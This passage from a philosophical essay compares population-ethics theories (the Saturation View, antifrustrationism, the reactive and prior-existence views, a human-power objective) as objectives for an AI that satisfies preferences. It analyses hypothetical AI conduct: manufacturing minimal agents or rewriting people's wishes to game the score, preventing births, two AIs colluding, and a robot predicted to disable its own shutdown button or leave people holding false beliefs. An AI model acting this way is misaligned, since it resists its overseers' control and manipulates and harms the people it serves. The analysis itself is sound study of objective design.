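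MacAskill offers three more reasons to value variety. First, suppose some moment of love or insight would be more wonderful than anything anyone has experienced, but very slightly less good than another moment that takes the same resources. A world that only repeats the better moment seems to have lost something. Second, most people would choose a long life of varied joys over endless repetition of their best experience, even with a guarantee against boredom, and he asks why variety should matter within a life but not across lives. Finally, first instances seem special. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than its thousandth replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth.

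All this could be true even if variety had no value of its own, because variety helps people explore and learn, and is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what is valuable. MacAskill accepts both points but replies that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for them. His reply relies on the same intuition, which a sceptic will still attribute to variety's usefulness or to hedging.

In a discussion of MacAskill's forum post, Paolo Lammens argued that people who picture a uniform world can't help picturing how boring it would be to live there. The welfare figures already include any such boredom, so treating it as a loss of variety too would count it twice. A reader of *The Saturation View* on LessWrong imagined choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly lesser one, with no memory of having had either before. The reader would pick the amazing one every time, just as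 a film would be as good on the twentieth viewing if one had forgotten the first nineteen. This weakens the argument from variety within a life, because copies of a person don't remember each other's lives either.

People's wants also already reflect some of the value of variety. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter pointed out that people who want real friends, different from themselves, would be much worse off in Homogeneity than the example assumes. Their unmet wants would lower a count of satisfied preferences. But the count would not restrain an AI that designs the wants, because the AI could create minimal agents that don't want friends.

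### How the theory works

MacAskill compares the possible kinds of life or experience to the points on a colour wheel in the dark, with an array of tiny lights aimed at it. Each life adds current to the light at its own point and to those nearby. The more current a light already has, the less any extra current brightens it, and no point can pass a certain brightness. The best world lights as much of the wheel as possible.

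The formal version has five parts:

1. Every unit of value has a kind t and a welfare level u. A unit can be a whole life, an experience or a single satisfied preference. Welfare isn't part of the kind, so a slightly happier cellist is still the same kind of cellist.
2. The kinds form a space in which the distance d(t, s) shows how unlike two kinds are.
3. Each unit with positive welfare adds intensity at its own point and, more weakly, at nearby points. The total at point s is I(s) = Σ uᵢ κ(d(tᵢ, s)/R(uᵢ)). Here R is how far a unit reaches, which can be greater for higher welfare, and κ falls from 1 at the unit's own point to 0 at the edge of its reach.
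4. A saturation function φ converts intensity into illumination. It rises from 0 towards 1 and gets flatter as it rises.
5. The value of the world is the illumination added up over the whole space, V = ∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) ds, where C(s) is the most value that point s can supply. The total of C is finite. Negative welfare goes through the same steps separately, and the result counts against the positive value.

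This resembles the sum over kinds, Σ f(nₖ), with two changes. First, the contributions of neighbouring kinds overlap, so trivial variants add little more than plain copies would, as with the similarity-sensitive indices. Second, f has an upper limit, unlike the square root. Value levels off separately in each region of similar kinds, whereas under a number-dampened view it levels off as the whole population grows.

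The Saturation View also avoids a fault of the product N × D. Because φ always rises, satisfying another preference of a common kind never lowers the score, so an AI would have no reason to stop bread deliveries or eliminate the taste for quiet music.

### A grid of nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a square of nine cells, one for each kind of life. The eight outer cells are for kinds with substantial welfare, good or bad. The centre cell is for lives whose welfare lies between −0.01 and 0.01. An outer life divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, so a life in a corner contributes to four cells and a life in the middle of a side contributes to six. A life in the centre contributes only to its own cell. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

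In his example, two lives of a corner kind have a total welfare of 8, so they add 2 to each of four cells. One life of the neighbouring side kind has a welfare of 6 and adds 1 to each of six cells, which include the same four. Four cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, which gives a positive value of 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. A life in another corner has a welfare of −4, which puts a negative intensity of 1 in each of four cells and subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world's total value is 2.

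A world with only one kind of life can add value to at most six cells, so its total value stays below 6 however many copies it contains. A world with all eight outer kinds can approach a value of 9. The table compares the two worlds at the same total welfare, split equally among the eight kinds in the varied world.

| Total welfare | One side kind | All eight outer kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
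| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| 6,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

At low totals, variety makes little difference. If the single kind yielded five times as much welfare from the same resources, the world with only that kind would score higher until the varied world's total welfare reached about 16. Beyond that, the varied world would score higher despite having a fifth as much welfare.

The ceiling also limits gambling. Suppose an AI can keep the varied world as it is, or accept a 0.1% risk of losing everything for a 99.9% chance of ten times the welfare. A maximizer of total welfare accepts every time, and after 50,000 such gambles its chance of having anything left is about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. On the grid, the AI accepts at 600 and at 6,000 units of welfare but refuses at 60,000, where the risk lowers expected value by about 0.009 and success would add less than 0.002. A commenter on Forethought's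 newsletter asked why φ should have a limit, when a logarithm also flattens. With a logarithm, the stakes would have to grow much faster for the AI to keep accepting, but some prize would always be large enough to justify the risk.

### How the theory blocks the repugnant conclusion

Lives barely worth living can light only the centre cell, so a world of such lives is worth less than 1, however large it is. A single excellent life in a corner cell, with a welfare of 4, is worth 2.

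The Mere Addition Paradox therefore fails at its second step. MacAskill starts with 10⁴⁹ people of each of the eight outer kinds, all with a welfare of 10, and adds 10¹⁰⁰ people with a welfare of 0.001. This makes the world slightly better. The second step replaces this population with a more equal one that has higher total welfare but in which every life is barely worth living. The principle that favours equality no longer recommends this step, because it now applies only when the kinds stay the same, and the new population would leave most of the grid dark.

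All this depends on a condition that MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, which requires that the best world made up only of barely positive units be worth less than the best world made up of better ones. A reader of *The Saturation View* on LessWrong noticed that if barely positive lives could belong to every kind on the grid, enough of them would light all nine cells and the repugnant conclusion would return.

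MacAskill defends the condition in two ways. First, some experiences, such as creative insight or awe, don't seem to exist in barely positive forms, so low welfare comes in fewer kinds. Second, he treats kinds, distances and reach as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", and reasons that because the repugnant conclusion is repugnant, whatever variety the huge population contains can't be worth having.

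In the comments on MacAskill's forum post, Lammens called this an ad hoc patch and thought it just as plausible that barely good lives come in more varieties than excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* similarly objects that the map isn't based on independent facts and that its makers calibrated it to their own intuitions. Philosophers often adjust a theory to fit their considered judgments, so this calibration may be acceptable as philosophy. It is less useful to someone writing an objective function, who would need to specify every distance in advance and couldn't consult MacAskill's intuitions about kinds of life nobody has yet imagined.

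### Satisfied preferences as the units of value

MacAskill prefers experiences as the units, but the formulas work equally well for satisfied preferences. The theory can therefore serve as an exact version of Waser's rule, and the budget of 10,000 units provides a test. That budget can satisfy either 1,000 human preferences (ten of each of 100 kinds) or the preferences of 5,000 identical minimal agents. Suppose that every satisfied preference has a welfare of 1, that the kinds don't overlap, and that each kind contributes n/(n + m), where n is the number of satisfied preferences of that kind and the constant m is the number at which a kind reaches half its ceiling.

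| m | Score for serving people | Score for identical minimal agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.833 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00498 |

People win only if m is below about 1,240, and MacAskill wants it to be far higher. He recommends what he calls soft saturation, on which value grows almost in proportion to welfare until a kind is extremely common. In his example, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get past halfway to the ceiling. Below such numbers, the theory is nearly the same as the total view. He intends this because he thinks the total view is about right in normal situations.

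For a maximizer, variety therefore matters only after an enormous amount of repetition. A minimal agent takes a fifth of the resources that a human preference does, so the AI would start with minimal agents. It would turn to people only when the value of one more agent had fallen to a fifth of its starting level, which happens after about 1.24 × m agents. If m is 10³⁶, the AI makes more than 10³⁶ identical agents before it satisfies a single human preference. MacAskill also suggests a function that stays almost straight until close to the limit, φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k) with k = 10. With that function, the agents' value would reach about 97% of its ceiling before the AI satisfied any human preferences, compared with 55% under the simpler formula.

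Lowering m would protect people from the copies, but it would also reduce the value of satisfying preferences that many people share. If m is 10, the thousandth villager's freedom from pain adds about 1/9,000 as much value as the first satisfied wish of a new kind.

Confinement might help if a designer rated satisfying a wish for a lit lamp as barely positive, because all the agents with such wishes could then together add only a little to the world's value. But the AI could give new agents better wants. Shulman and Bostrom note that designers could use virtual reality to satisfy digital minds' wishes for love, knowledge and achievement. It would be hard to dismiss satisfying those wishes as barely positive. Even on MacAskill's grid, confinement limits the total contribution of the agents that need the fewest resources, but it doesn't make the first ones any less worth creating.

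Once the kinds of preference that take few resources to satisfy were nearly saturated, an AI would look for kinds not yet represented, and most of these might be far from anything human. In his responses to the comments, MacAskill accepts that a joyful and very diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were human-inspired and none were alien or machine-like. An AI following the theory would therefore have a reason to create wants that no human has ever had.

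### One experience or two

Under the theory, a copy of a contented mind is nearly as valuable as the original until copies are very common. Someone might deny that the copy adds any experience at all. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and argues for Duplication.

His main argument is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no new pain, so it would not be wrong for that reason. In an infinite universe, random processes would produce every possible brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause a new pain or pleasure. Unification also makes a brain's consciousness depend on the states of distant brains. A brain might begin to have experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop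 two minutes later.

Under Unification, an AI would have no reason to make exact copies, but it would have reason to make trivial variants. MacAskill explains that an exact copy would add nothing, while a copy with one background object in a different shade would add its full value. The ideal future under Unification would contain a vast number of almost identical lives. On the Saturation View, the exact copy and the near-copy both add almost as much as the original, and both add less and less as their region fills up. A commenter on *The Reified Referent*, a forum post critical of the theory, found this smoothness attractive, since it would be strange if changing one pixel in each of a hundred identical visual fields turned the worth of one experience into the worth of a hundred.

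Duplication also creates a loophole. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind on copper wires. Sliding a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component turns the machine into two computers running the same program. On his account, this produces two streams of experience. If each stream has its own satisfied preferences, an AI could double N by adding insulation. Under the Saturation View, the added preferences would count for almost their full value until that kind of mind became very common.

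### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, thought it obvious that Homogeneity is better, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and nobody benefits from the added variety. He cited Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that if only benefits to individuals counted, nature, art and knowledge could have no independent value either. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life accepts many moments that are less good than they could have been, and no one can legitimately complain on behalf of those moments. If the boundaries between people aren't morally deep, as many utilitarians think, the same reasoning applies across lives.

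*The Reified Referent* makes the objection more concrete by imagining two people in sealed rooms. In one world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the other world, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good, and neither person would care which world they were in. The post argues that anyone who prefers the varied world is imagining an observer who sees into both rooms. A commenter replied that adding up welfare is also a choice that some outside judge has to make, and the author admitted to being puzzled by the comparison.

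The objection is especially strong against an objective built on preferences. James's principle was to satisfy demands, and nobody in the sealed rooms demands variety. If people do want to live in a varied world, that is already one of their preferences, and an AI can count it without a separate term for diversity.

### Inequality and unusual people

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different worry, which MacAskill quotes. The view might favor giving spare resources to one person over sharing them, because in an equal world of a billion medium-good lives, that kind of life is saturated, while nobody lives the life of a wealthy tycoon.

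MacAskill concedes that this can happen. But welfare isn't part of what defines a kind, so making someone better off doesn't in itself add variety. The character of their life would have to change too, and when variety is the same, inequality is never an improvement. This reply is correct but only partly reassuring, because great wealth usually does change the character of a life.

If whole lives are the units, the theory also favours helping people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people are worse off and would gain more. An identical twin asked in the comments on Forethought's newsletter whether he now had less moral worth than other people. This implication is a major reason MacAskill prefers smaller units, such as experiences. An unusual person's toothache is much like anyone else's, so it would get no special weight.

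When the units are satisfied preferences, the favouritism applies to wants rather than people. A wish for a harpsichord is rarer than a wish for bread, so once bread is near saturation, the AI would give a musician a harpsichord before it gave a hungry villager bread. Another commenter described the extreme case, in which so many people have already had perfect bliss that giving the same bliss to any number of others is worth less than the first chocolate sweet anyone has ever eaten. Under soft saturation such cases still arise, but only when the numbers are astronomical.

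### Suffering that becomes cheap

MacAskill considers his theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once there is enough of one kind of suffering, more of it hardly matters.

In the grid, a world containing only 100 people of one corner kind, each with a welfare of −10, has a value of −3.984. Adding another 100 people in the same agony lowers the value only to −3.992, a loss of 0.0080. Adding a single life in an empty cell, with a welfare of 0.009 and so barely worth living, raises the value by 0.0089. Under the theory, the two additions together are therefore an improvement.

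In the comments on MacAskill's forum post, Tobias Häberli pointed out that torture is no less bad for its victim because others have suffered similarly. On LessWrong, a reader of *The Saturation View* thought the theory might make factory farming count for less because the animals' suffering is so repetitive. Similarly, the more common a frustrated wish became, the less reason an AI counting preferences would have to prevent another instance of it.

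If a designer gave only good things a ceiling and let bad things add up without limit, a large enough number of lives just below neutral would outweigh any utopia, and a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome would dominate every decision. MacAskill replies that under uncertainty, any theory with a limit on badness faces the problem that extra suffering counts for too little when there is already a lot of it. Suppose there is an even chance that the universe is empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. An option that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion suffering lives in the second can have a positive expected value. He would make the limit astronomically large so that the problem arises only in extraordinary worlds, but a capable AI might be able to produce one.

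He is also unsure whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. One version of the theory treats all suffering as a single kind, so a hell with many different tortures is no worse than one that repeats the same torture. This settles how the two hells compare, but further suffering would still add little badness once there was already a lot of it.

### Lives of great joy and great suffering

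A life can be barely worth living because it contains little of anything, or because enormous joys and torments almost cancel out. Parfit called the second type rollercoaster lives. They can be as varied as excellent lives, so if whole lives are the units, low-welfare confinement has trouble excluding them and the repugnant conclusion returns.

MacAskill responds by counting the joys and torments separately. The theory then implies that a huge population of rollercoaster lives can be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. He doesn't find this version repugnant and is commissioning research on whether other people do. A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* argued that if arbitrarily complicated computations can have experiences, there may be no limit to the number of distinct experiences. The value of lives full of unique joys and torments would then never saturate,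 and enough of them could outweigh any paradise. The theory avoids this only by stipulating that the whole space of experiences has a finite total value, however many distinct experiences it contains.

### A universe that is already full

On the Saturation View, the value of a new life depends on what exists elsewhere, including in places nobody can observe. MacAskill argues that this dependence is mild. The values of two populations add up if they cover separate regions of the space of possible lives, and each life covers only a tiny part of that space. Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens therefore affect the value of a new life only if their lives closely resemble it. If trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks that would be a good reason to create something else. Häberli answers that population ethics tests its theories on very large populations,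 and that the Saturation View should face the same test as the total view.

The Saturation View has an advantage in an infinite universe, because the value it assigns to a world is always finite, while total welfare can be infinite or undefined. If an infinite universe contained only copies of one happy life, adding a few very different lives would still improve it. But if the universe is varied enough to contain every kind of life infinitely often, as in Bostrom's argument against Unification, every region is already at its ceiling and nothing anyone does can change its value. Several commenters raised this problem.

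MacAskill acknowledges that our universe may be like this. He could accept that a full universe can't get better, but he leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Adding a life to a full region then makes an infinitely small improvement, which is enough to break ties. With the grid's formula, adding n units of welfare to a region with infinite intensity H raises its illumination by about n/H². An AI in such a universe would choose almost entirely by how common each kind of life is everywhere else, which it would have no way to find out.

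## Objectives that give no credit for new or altered preferences

Even under the Saturation View, an AI gets credit for satisfying preferences that it created itself. A designer could withdraw that credit altogether, so the AI would gain nothing by making a minimal agent or adding a wish that is already satisfied. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, mostly as theories of what is good for people, and each has its own drawbacks.

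### Counting only frustrated preferences

Suppose someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Kate now has a satisfied preference that she didn't have before. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, doubts that anyone has done her a favour. He argues for antifrustrationism, the doctrine that having a satisfied preference and having no preference at all are equally good. His argument has three premises:

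1. How good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied.
2. A satisfied preference is exactly as good as the absence of that preference.
3. A preference is better satisfied than frustrated.

In Christoph Fehige's view, a frustrated preference is worse than none, and only reducing frustration can improve a world. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes him as saying, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

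The philosopher Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*, compares creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference only cancels. The chapter begins with an argument from the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand there would be no pigs. Stephen treats the pig's existence as a credit, which satisfied preferences can't provide if they only cancel debits.

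An AI following this rule would subtract one point for each frustrated preference and add nothing for satisfied ones. The village, with 600 of its 1,000 preferences satisfied, scores −400, and adding a million minimal agents with their lamps lit would not change that. The simplest form of the replacement argument also fails. A person with 60 satisfied and 40 frustrated preferences scores −40. If killing that person frustrates all 100, the score falls to −100, however many contented minimal agents take their place.

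The second premise is the doubtful one. Kate's wish is idle, but other new wishes seem to do people good. Heathwood points out that introducing a friend to a hobby they come to love plausibly benefits them. Someone who agrees with Fehige could reply that the friend already wanted to enjoy life and that the hobby satisfies this older wish. This reply explains many such cases, but not that of a newborn baby, who has no wishes about the distant future and would still seem to lose a great deal by dying.

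### The empty world

A world with no preferences scores 0, and nothing can score higher. If the villagers had 999 of their 1,000 preferences satisfied, the village would score −1 and rank below a world with no preferences. The blog post *empty universe* (2011) applies the debit view to three worlds that Singer compares, and the one without sentient beings ranks highest. According to the post, Singer is uneasy about this result and suggests that some things may have value independent of anyone's preferences.

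The ranking of inhabited worlds is odd too. A million people who each have 99 of their 100 wishes satisfied score −1,000,000. Ten thousand people who each have only 10 of their 100 wishes satisfied score −900,000, so their world ranks higher.

Fehige accepts that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born. The Center for Reducing Suffering tries to soften this conclusion by noting that antifrustrationism can count an early death as a loss, because death can frustrate preferences and ruin life projects. Singer made a related point in a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2011). He agreed that credits can outweigh debits, but held that killing someone leaves a debit that creating an equally happy replacement does not cancel.

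This protects existing people only if killing them would prevent little frustration in later generations. Killing all the villagers would raise the number of frustrated preferences from 400 to 1,000. If each later generation would add another 400, preventing two generations would avoid 800, more than the 600 that the killing added. The AI could do even better by persuading everyone not to have children.

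Antifrustrationism only ranks worlds, so a person can accept the ranking and still believe, on other moral principles, that killing is wrong. An AI that maximizes the ranking has no other principles unless a designer adds them. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* that the debit view is untenable.

Education would also suffer. A child who learns to read comes to want books, and some of those wants will go unmet. If satisfied wants add nothing to the score and each unmet one subtracts a point, the AI has a reason to keep the child from learning to read, unless the child already wants to read or reading prevents more frustration than it causes.

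The diversity term doesn't fit this rule. If the AI multiplied its score by D, a village with 400 frustrated preferences and a D of 20 would score −8,000, and doubling D would lower this to −16,000. The AI would therefore try to make satisfied preferences less varied. If the designer added wD instead, the AI could again earn points by creating satisfied preferences of new kinds, such as by making a minimal agent with a wholly new want whenever this raised D.

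### Counting only preferences that don't depend on the AI

Rawls argued that people who value overall satisfaction must be ready to abandon any attachment. The political philosopher Brian Barry replied in 1989 that this misreads the idea. He suggested that the good lies in satisfying the wants a person actually has, and that someone can favour this while being "neutral about making satisfied desires". The philosopher Alexander Dietz calls this the reactive view. On the opposite view, which he calls proactive, acquiring a new satisfied desire benefits a person directly.

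Suppose a person has a single frustrated wish, such as for a new roof. An AI can do nothing, satisfy the wish, swap it for one that is already satisfied, or leave it frustrated and add a second wish that is satisfied. Assume for now that the person has no wishes about their own wishes. The reactive score here is the number of satisfied wishes among those that exist whatever the AI does.

| Option | Bare count | Antifrustrationism | Reactive view |
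|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Satisfy the wish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap it for a satisfied wish | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a satisfied extra wish | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The bare count ranks all three interventions equally. Antifrustrationism removes the reward for adding a wish but not for swapping one, so if editing a wish takes 20 units and providing a roof takes 50, the AI will edit the wish. Only the reactive view ranks satisfying the original wish above the other two interventions.

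Now suppose the person also wishes that nobody tamper with what they want. If the AI leaves this second wish in place, the scores change:

| Option | Bare count | Antifrustrationism | Reactive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Satisfy the first wish | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Swap the first wish | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Add a satisfied extra wish | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Building the roof is now best under every rule. But the AI could also replace both wishes with satisfied ones, starting with the wish about tampering, as Zinke's preference adjustment machine would. Replacing the wishes scores 2 under the bare count and 0 under antifrustrationism, the same as building the roof. Under the reactive view, replacing them scores 0 and building the roof scores 2, because both original wishes still count and replacement satisfies neither.

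### What the reactive view costs

Dietz argues that every general version of the reactive view has serious drawbacks. In his main example, someone hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. On the reactive view, the hypnosis does her no good. But once she wants the book, giving it to her seems to benefit her. A bystander who knows about the planned hypnosis and orders the book in advance also seems to benefit her. The new wish must therefore count in some judgments and not in others.

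Dietz finds that the usual ways of restricting which wishes count don't achieve this:

- If wishes with the wrong sort of cause never count, the book does the woman no good even after she wants it. An AI could also still gain by producing wishes with the right sort of cause.
- If only her present wishes count, saving money that she will want later doesn't benefit her unless she already cares about it.
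- If only the wishes she has in the actual world count, she could have been well off in a world where she wanted different things and got none of them.
- If only wishes she would endorse after informed reflection count, the new wish may still qualify, because once she has it she may well endorse it.

A more promising version counts a wish for a decision-maker only if the wish's existence doesn't depend on what that decision-maker does at the time. The hypnotist gets no credit for creating the wish, but the bystander gets credit for ordering the book. However, this version makes a person's welfare depend on who is judging it and when. It also has the strange result that the woman should regard the hypnosis as a benefit, since she has no control over it, although the hypnotist should not.

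These problems matter less to someone writing an objective, which has to guide an AI's decisions but doesn't have to measure how well off anyone is. The philosopher Dale Dorsey takes a similar approach for people. He imagines an athlete with Olympic ambitions who could take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey grants that the pill would give the athlete a higher welfare score, but holds that the athlete has reason to promote what he already wants. Dietz objects that people can hardly have a self-interested reason to make themselves worse off. That is a fair objection to a theory of self-interest, but a designer can still tell the AI to leave the athlete's ambitions alone.

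The rule depends on the moment of decision, which is a bigger problem for an AI. Suppose it earns a reward each day for satisfying the wishes that existed that morning. On Monday it gives people 1,000 easy, unsatisfied wishes and earns nothing. On Tuesday it satisfies them and earns 1,000. If it maximizes its total reward over the week, it still has a reason to create wishes.

The designer could prevent this by scoring the AI's whole week against the wishes people had on Monday morning. Over twenty years, however, the AI would end up serving wishes that people had long ago given up. Voorhoeve made this objection to judging a changed person by their old values.

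Two AIs could also divide the work, with one creating wishes and the other satisfying them. The second would get full credit, because the wishes exist whatever it does. The first has no reason of its own to take part, but the second has a reason to offer it something in return. Galbraith's advertisers and manufacturers are in roughly this position. To prevent this, the designer would have to exclude wishes that any cooperating system had created, which would require tracing where each wish came from.

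The diversity term is safer under the reactive view if D covers only wishes that exist whatever the AI does, because the AI then can't raise D by inventing new kinds of wishes. It can still raise D by choosing which existing wishes to satisfy, which does harm under the wrong formula. Suppose 50 villagers want bread, 100 others each want something different, and the AI can satisfy them all. At q = 2, N × D is 1,298 if it does, but 10,201 if it satisfies the 100 others and gives bread to only one person. The AI would withhold 49 loaves to keep bread from becoming too common. With the sum of square roots, satisfying everyone scores 107.1 and withholding the loaves scores 101, so the AI has no reason to withhold them.

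### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Other rules restrict whose preferences count rather than which ones. On what Singer calls the prior existence view, a decision-maker should consider only beings who already exist or will exist whatever it does. An AI would then get no credit for creating minimal agents. The rule doesn't stop the AI from altering existing people's preferences, so a designer would have to combine it with the reactive view.

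This restriction works reasonably well when a decision has little effect on who exists, as when a doctor treats a patient. But a powerful AI would affect when people meet, where they live and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After a few generations, the existence of almost everyone alive would depend on what the AI had done.

Suppose the AI can cut down a forest to satisfy one more wish for each of the 100 villagers alive today, but doing so would leave each of 1,000 later villagers with 20 fewer satisfied wishes. That adds 100 satisfied wishes now and loses 20,000 later. If the choice also affects which children are born, none of the later villagers exists under both options, so the AI ignores their losses and cuts down the forest. The reactive view gives the same result, because the later villagers' wishes also depend on the decision.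 A weaker AI that didn't affect who was born would have to save the forest. So under both rules, future people lose protection as the AI becomes more powerful.

The comparison between two possible new agents also depends on what else the AI could do. Suppose the AI is certain to create an agent and can give it either 50 or 90 satisfied wishes. The agent will exist either way, so its wishes count and 90 is better. If the AI can also choose to create nobody, the agent's existence depends on the decision, so its wishes stop counting and all three options are equally good. The AI then has no reason to give the agent the better life, even if it still creates the agent.

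The rule also doesn't count suffering among new agents. An AI could create a million agents whose wishes were all frustrated, perhaps because they made useful workers, without lowering its score. The designer could instead count new agents' frustrated wishes but not their satisfied ones. A child who would have 60 wishes satisfied and 40 frustrated would then lower the score by 40, and the AI would have the same reason to prevent births as under antifrustrationism.

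Finally, agents who don't count when the AI creates them do count once they exist. An AI that protects today's villagers would avoid creating a million competitors for their electricity. But if a company created those agents, the AI would have to serve them, and their wishes would take fewer resources to satisfy than the villagers'. An automatic factory that nobody could switch off would have the same effect even before it produced any agents, because its future agents would be certain to exist.

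### Rewarding what people are able to achieve

In the remaining approach, an AI increases people's ability to reach a wide range of goals they might have, without trying to find out which goals they actually have. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In the simplest case, each way things could turn out is a possible goal.

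The calculation begins with a prediction of how each person would behave if they had a given goal. The prediction allows for habits, social norms and mistakes. From this the AI estimates V, the probability that the person would reach the goal, taking account of its own behaviour and everyone else's. It then adds up these probabilities over all the possible goals, after raising each to a power ζ:

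X = Σ V^ζ

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. If a person can choose between two outcomes and be sure of getting either, X is 1² + 1² = 2. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, X is 4 × 0.5² = 1. X is an effective number of goals, and reliable choices count for more than uncertain ones. The person's power in bits is log₂ X, which is 1 for the sure choice and 0 for the coin tosses.

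For a group, the score at a given moment is

U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η

where the sum runs over people. The constant ξ determines how strongly the score protects people with little power, and η discourages the AI from letting people's power vary greatly over time. With ξ at 1, two people with eight options each contribute 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25 to the sum. If one has 1,000 options and the other has two, they contribute 0.501, so the AI prefers the equal division.

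The AI adds up these scores over time, giving later ones less weight, and usually but not always takes the action with the best total. Heitzig and Potham allow these exceptions because the formula may miss important aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it fully could damage whatever it misses.

Several of the incentives are attractive. A preference can't dominate by being strong, because each goal contributes only a probability between 0 and 1. Changing what someone wants doesn't in itself raise their power. A transplant patient would probably do better than under a bare count of satisfied preferences, since a dead person can no longer pursue any goal. The AI also has a reason not to give people too many options. If people make more mistakes as a menu grows, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β at 3 and ζ at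 2, this is about 19.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a human and a green square the human wanted to reach. The robot wasn't told about the square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help without knowing what someone wants, at least in a tiny world. The experiment couldn't test how the objective divides power among people because it included only one human.

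They also predict less desirable behaviour. The robot might disable a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might let people keep false beliefs about each other if the truth would make their goals harder to reach. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

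### Power when the population can change

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from a list of conditions, one of which is that adding an infinitely powerful person should leave the group's total unchanged. Real people have limited power, so each additional person lowers the total under this formula.

The 2025 version has the same consequence. With ξ at 1, ten people with eight options each have a sum of 1.25. An eleventh person with eight options raises the sum to 1.375, which lowers the score. Even a newcomer with a million options would raise the sum, though very slightly. The sum is smallest when nobody exists, so no world scores higher than the empty one, as under antifrustrationism.

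An AI that could influence the birth rate would therefore have a reason to lower it. It would also have a reason to kill if dead people drop out of the sum, because removing a person's term of 0.125 raises the score. If dead people stay in the sum, killing lowers the score, because a person with no influence over anything has an X of 1 in a predictable world, so their term rises from 0.125 to 1. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, but don't try to solve them.

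Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the penalty for each newcomer but bring back the incentive to manufacture agents. The ten people have an average term of 0.125, which corresponds to eight options each. If the AI adds 990 digital agents that count as people and have a million options each, the average falls to 0.00125. That corresponds to about 800 options each, although none of the original ten has gained any.

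In this objective, diversity is the variety of goals a person can reach. People don't have to want different things, but those who do are better able to pursue them. Deciding what counts as a kind is still difficult, because X depends on how finely the designer divides up the possible goals. Someone who can choose among 1,000 shades of blue for a lamp has almost 10 bits of power if each shade is a separate goal, while someone who can choose among eight careers has 3. Heitzig and Potham recognize that a badly chosen set of goals could make an AI's assessment too optimistic.

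The objective also omits much of what attracted Waser, since people could have enormous power but few satisfied wishes. The 2026 paper suggests a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives those goals more weight. That would make the AI more useful, but it would also give it a reason to change what people want again, because it could raise the score by moving people towards goals they can already reach.

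### Variety as a limit

Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could treat human power as a constraint while it maximized something else. For example, it might be required to keep long-term power from falling below its starting level. A designer could treat variety the same way. The AI would satisfy wishes that exist independently of it and be required to keep D above a fixed floor. It would get no credit for exceeding the floor, so it would have little reason to create agents that each want a different numeral.

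The AI might still create wishes to make up for variety it had destroyed elsewhere, so the floor should cover only wishes that the AI did not create. Even then, a floor under D would be too weak, because dropping a compromise can raise D. In the village where some people want silence, some want dancing and some want quiet music, an AI that stopped satisfying the wishes for quiet music would raise D further above the floor.

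A separate minimum for each kind of wish would prevent this. For example, the AI would have to keep satisfying at least as many wishes for quiet music as it found when it arrived. But people lose interest in some things, such as telegraph service, and the AI shouldn't have to keep providing them. A minimum could also become impossible to meet, for instance if a fire destroyed every harpsichord, so the designer would need a rule for that case.

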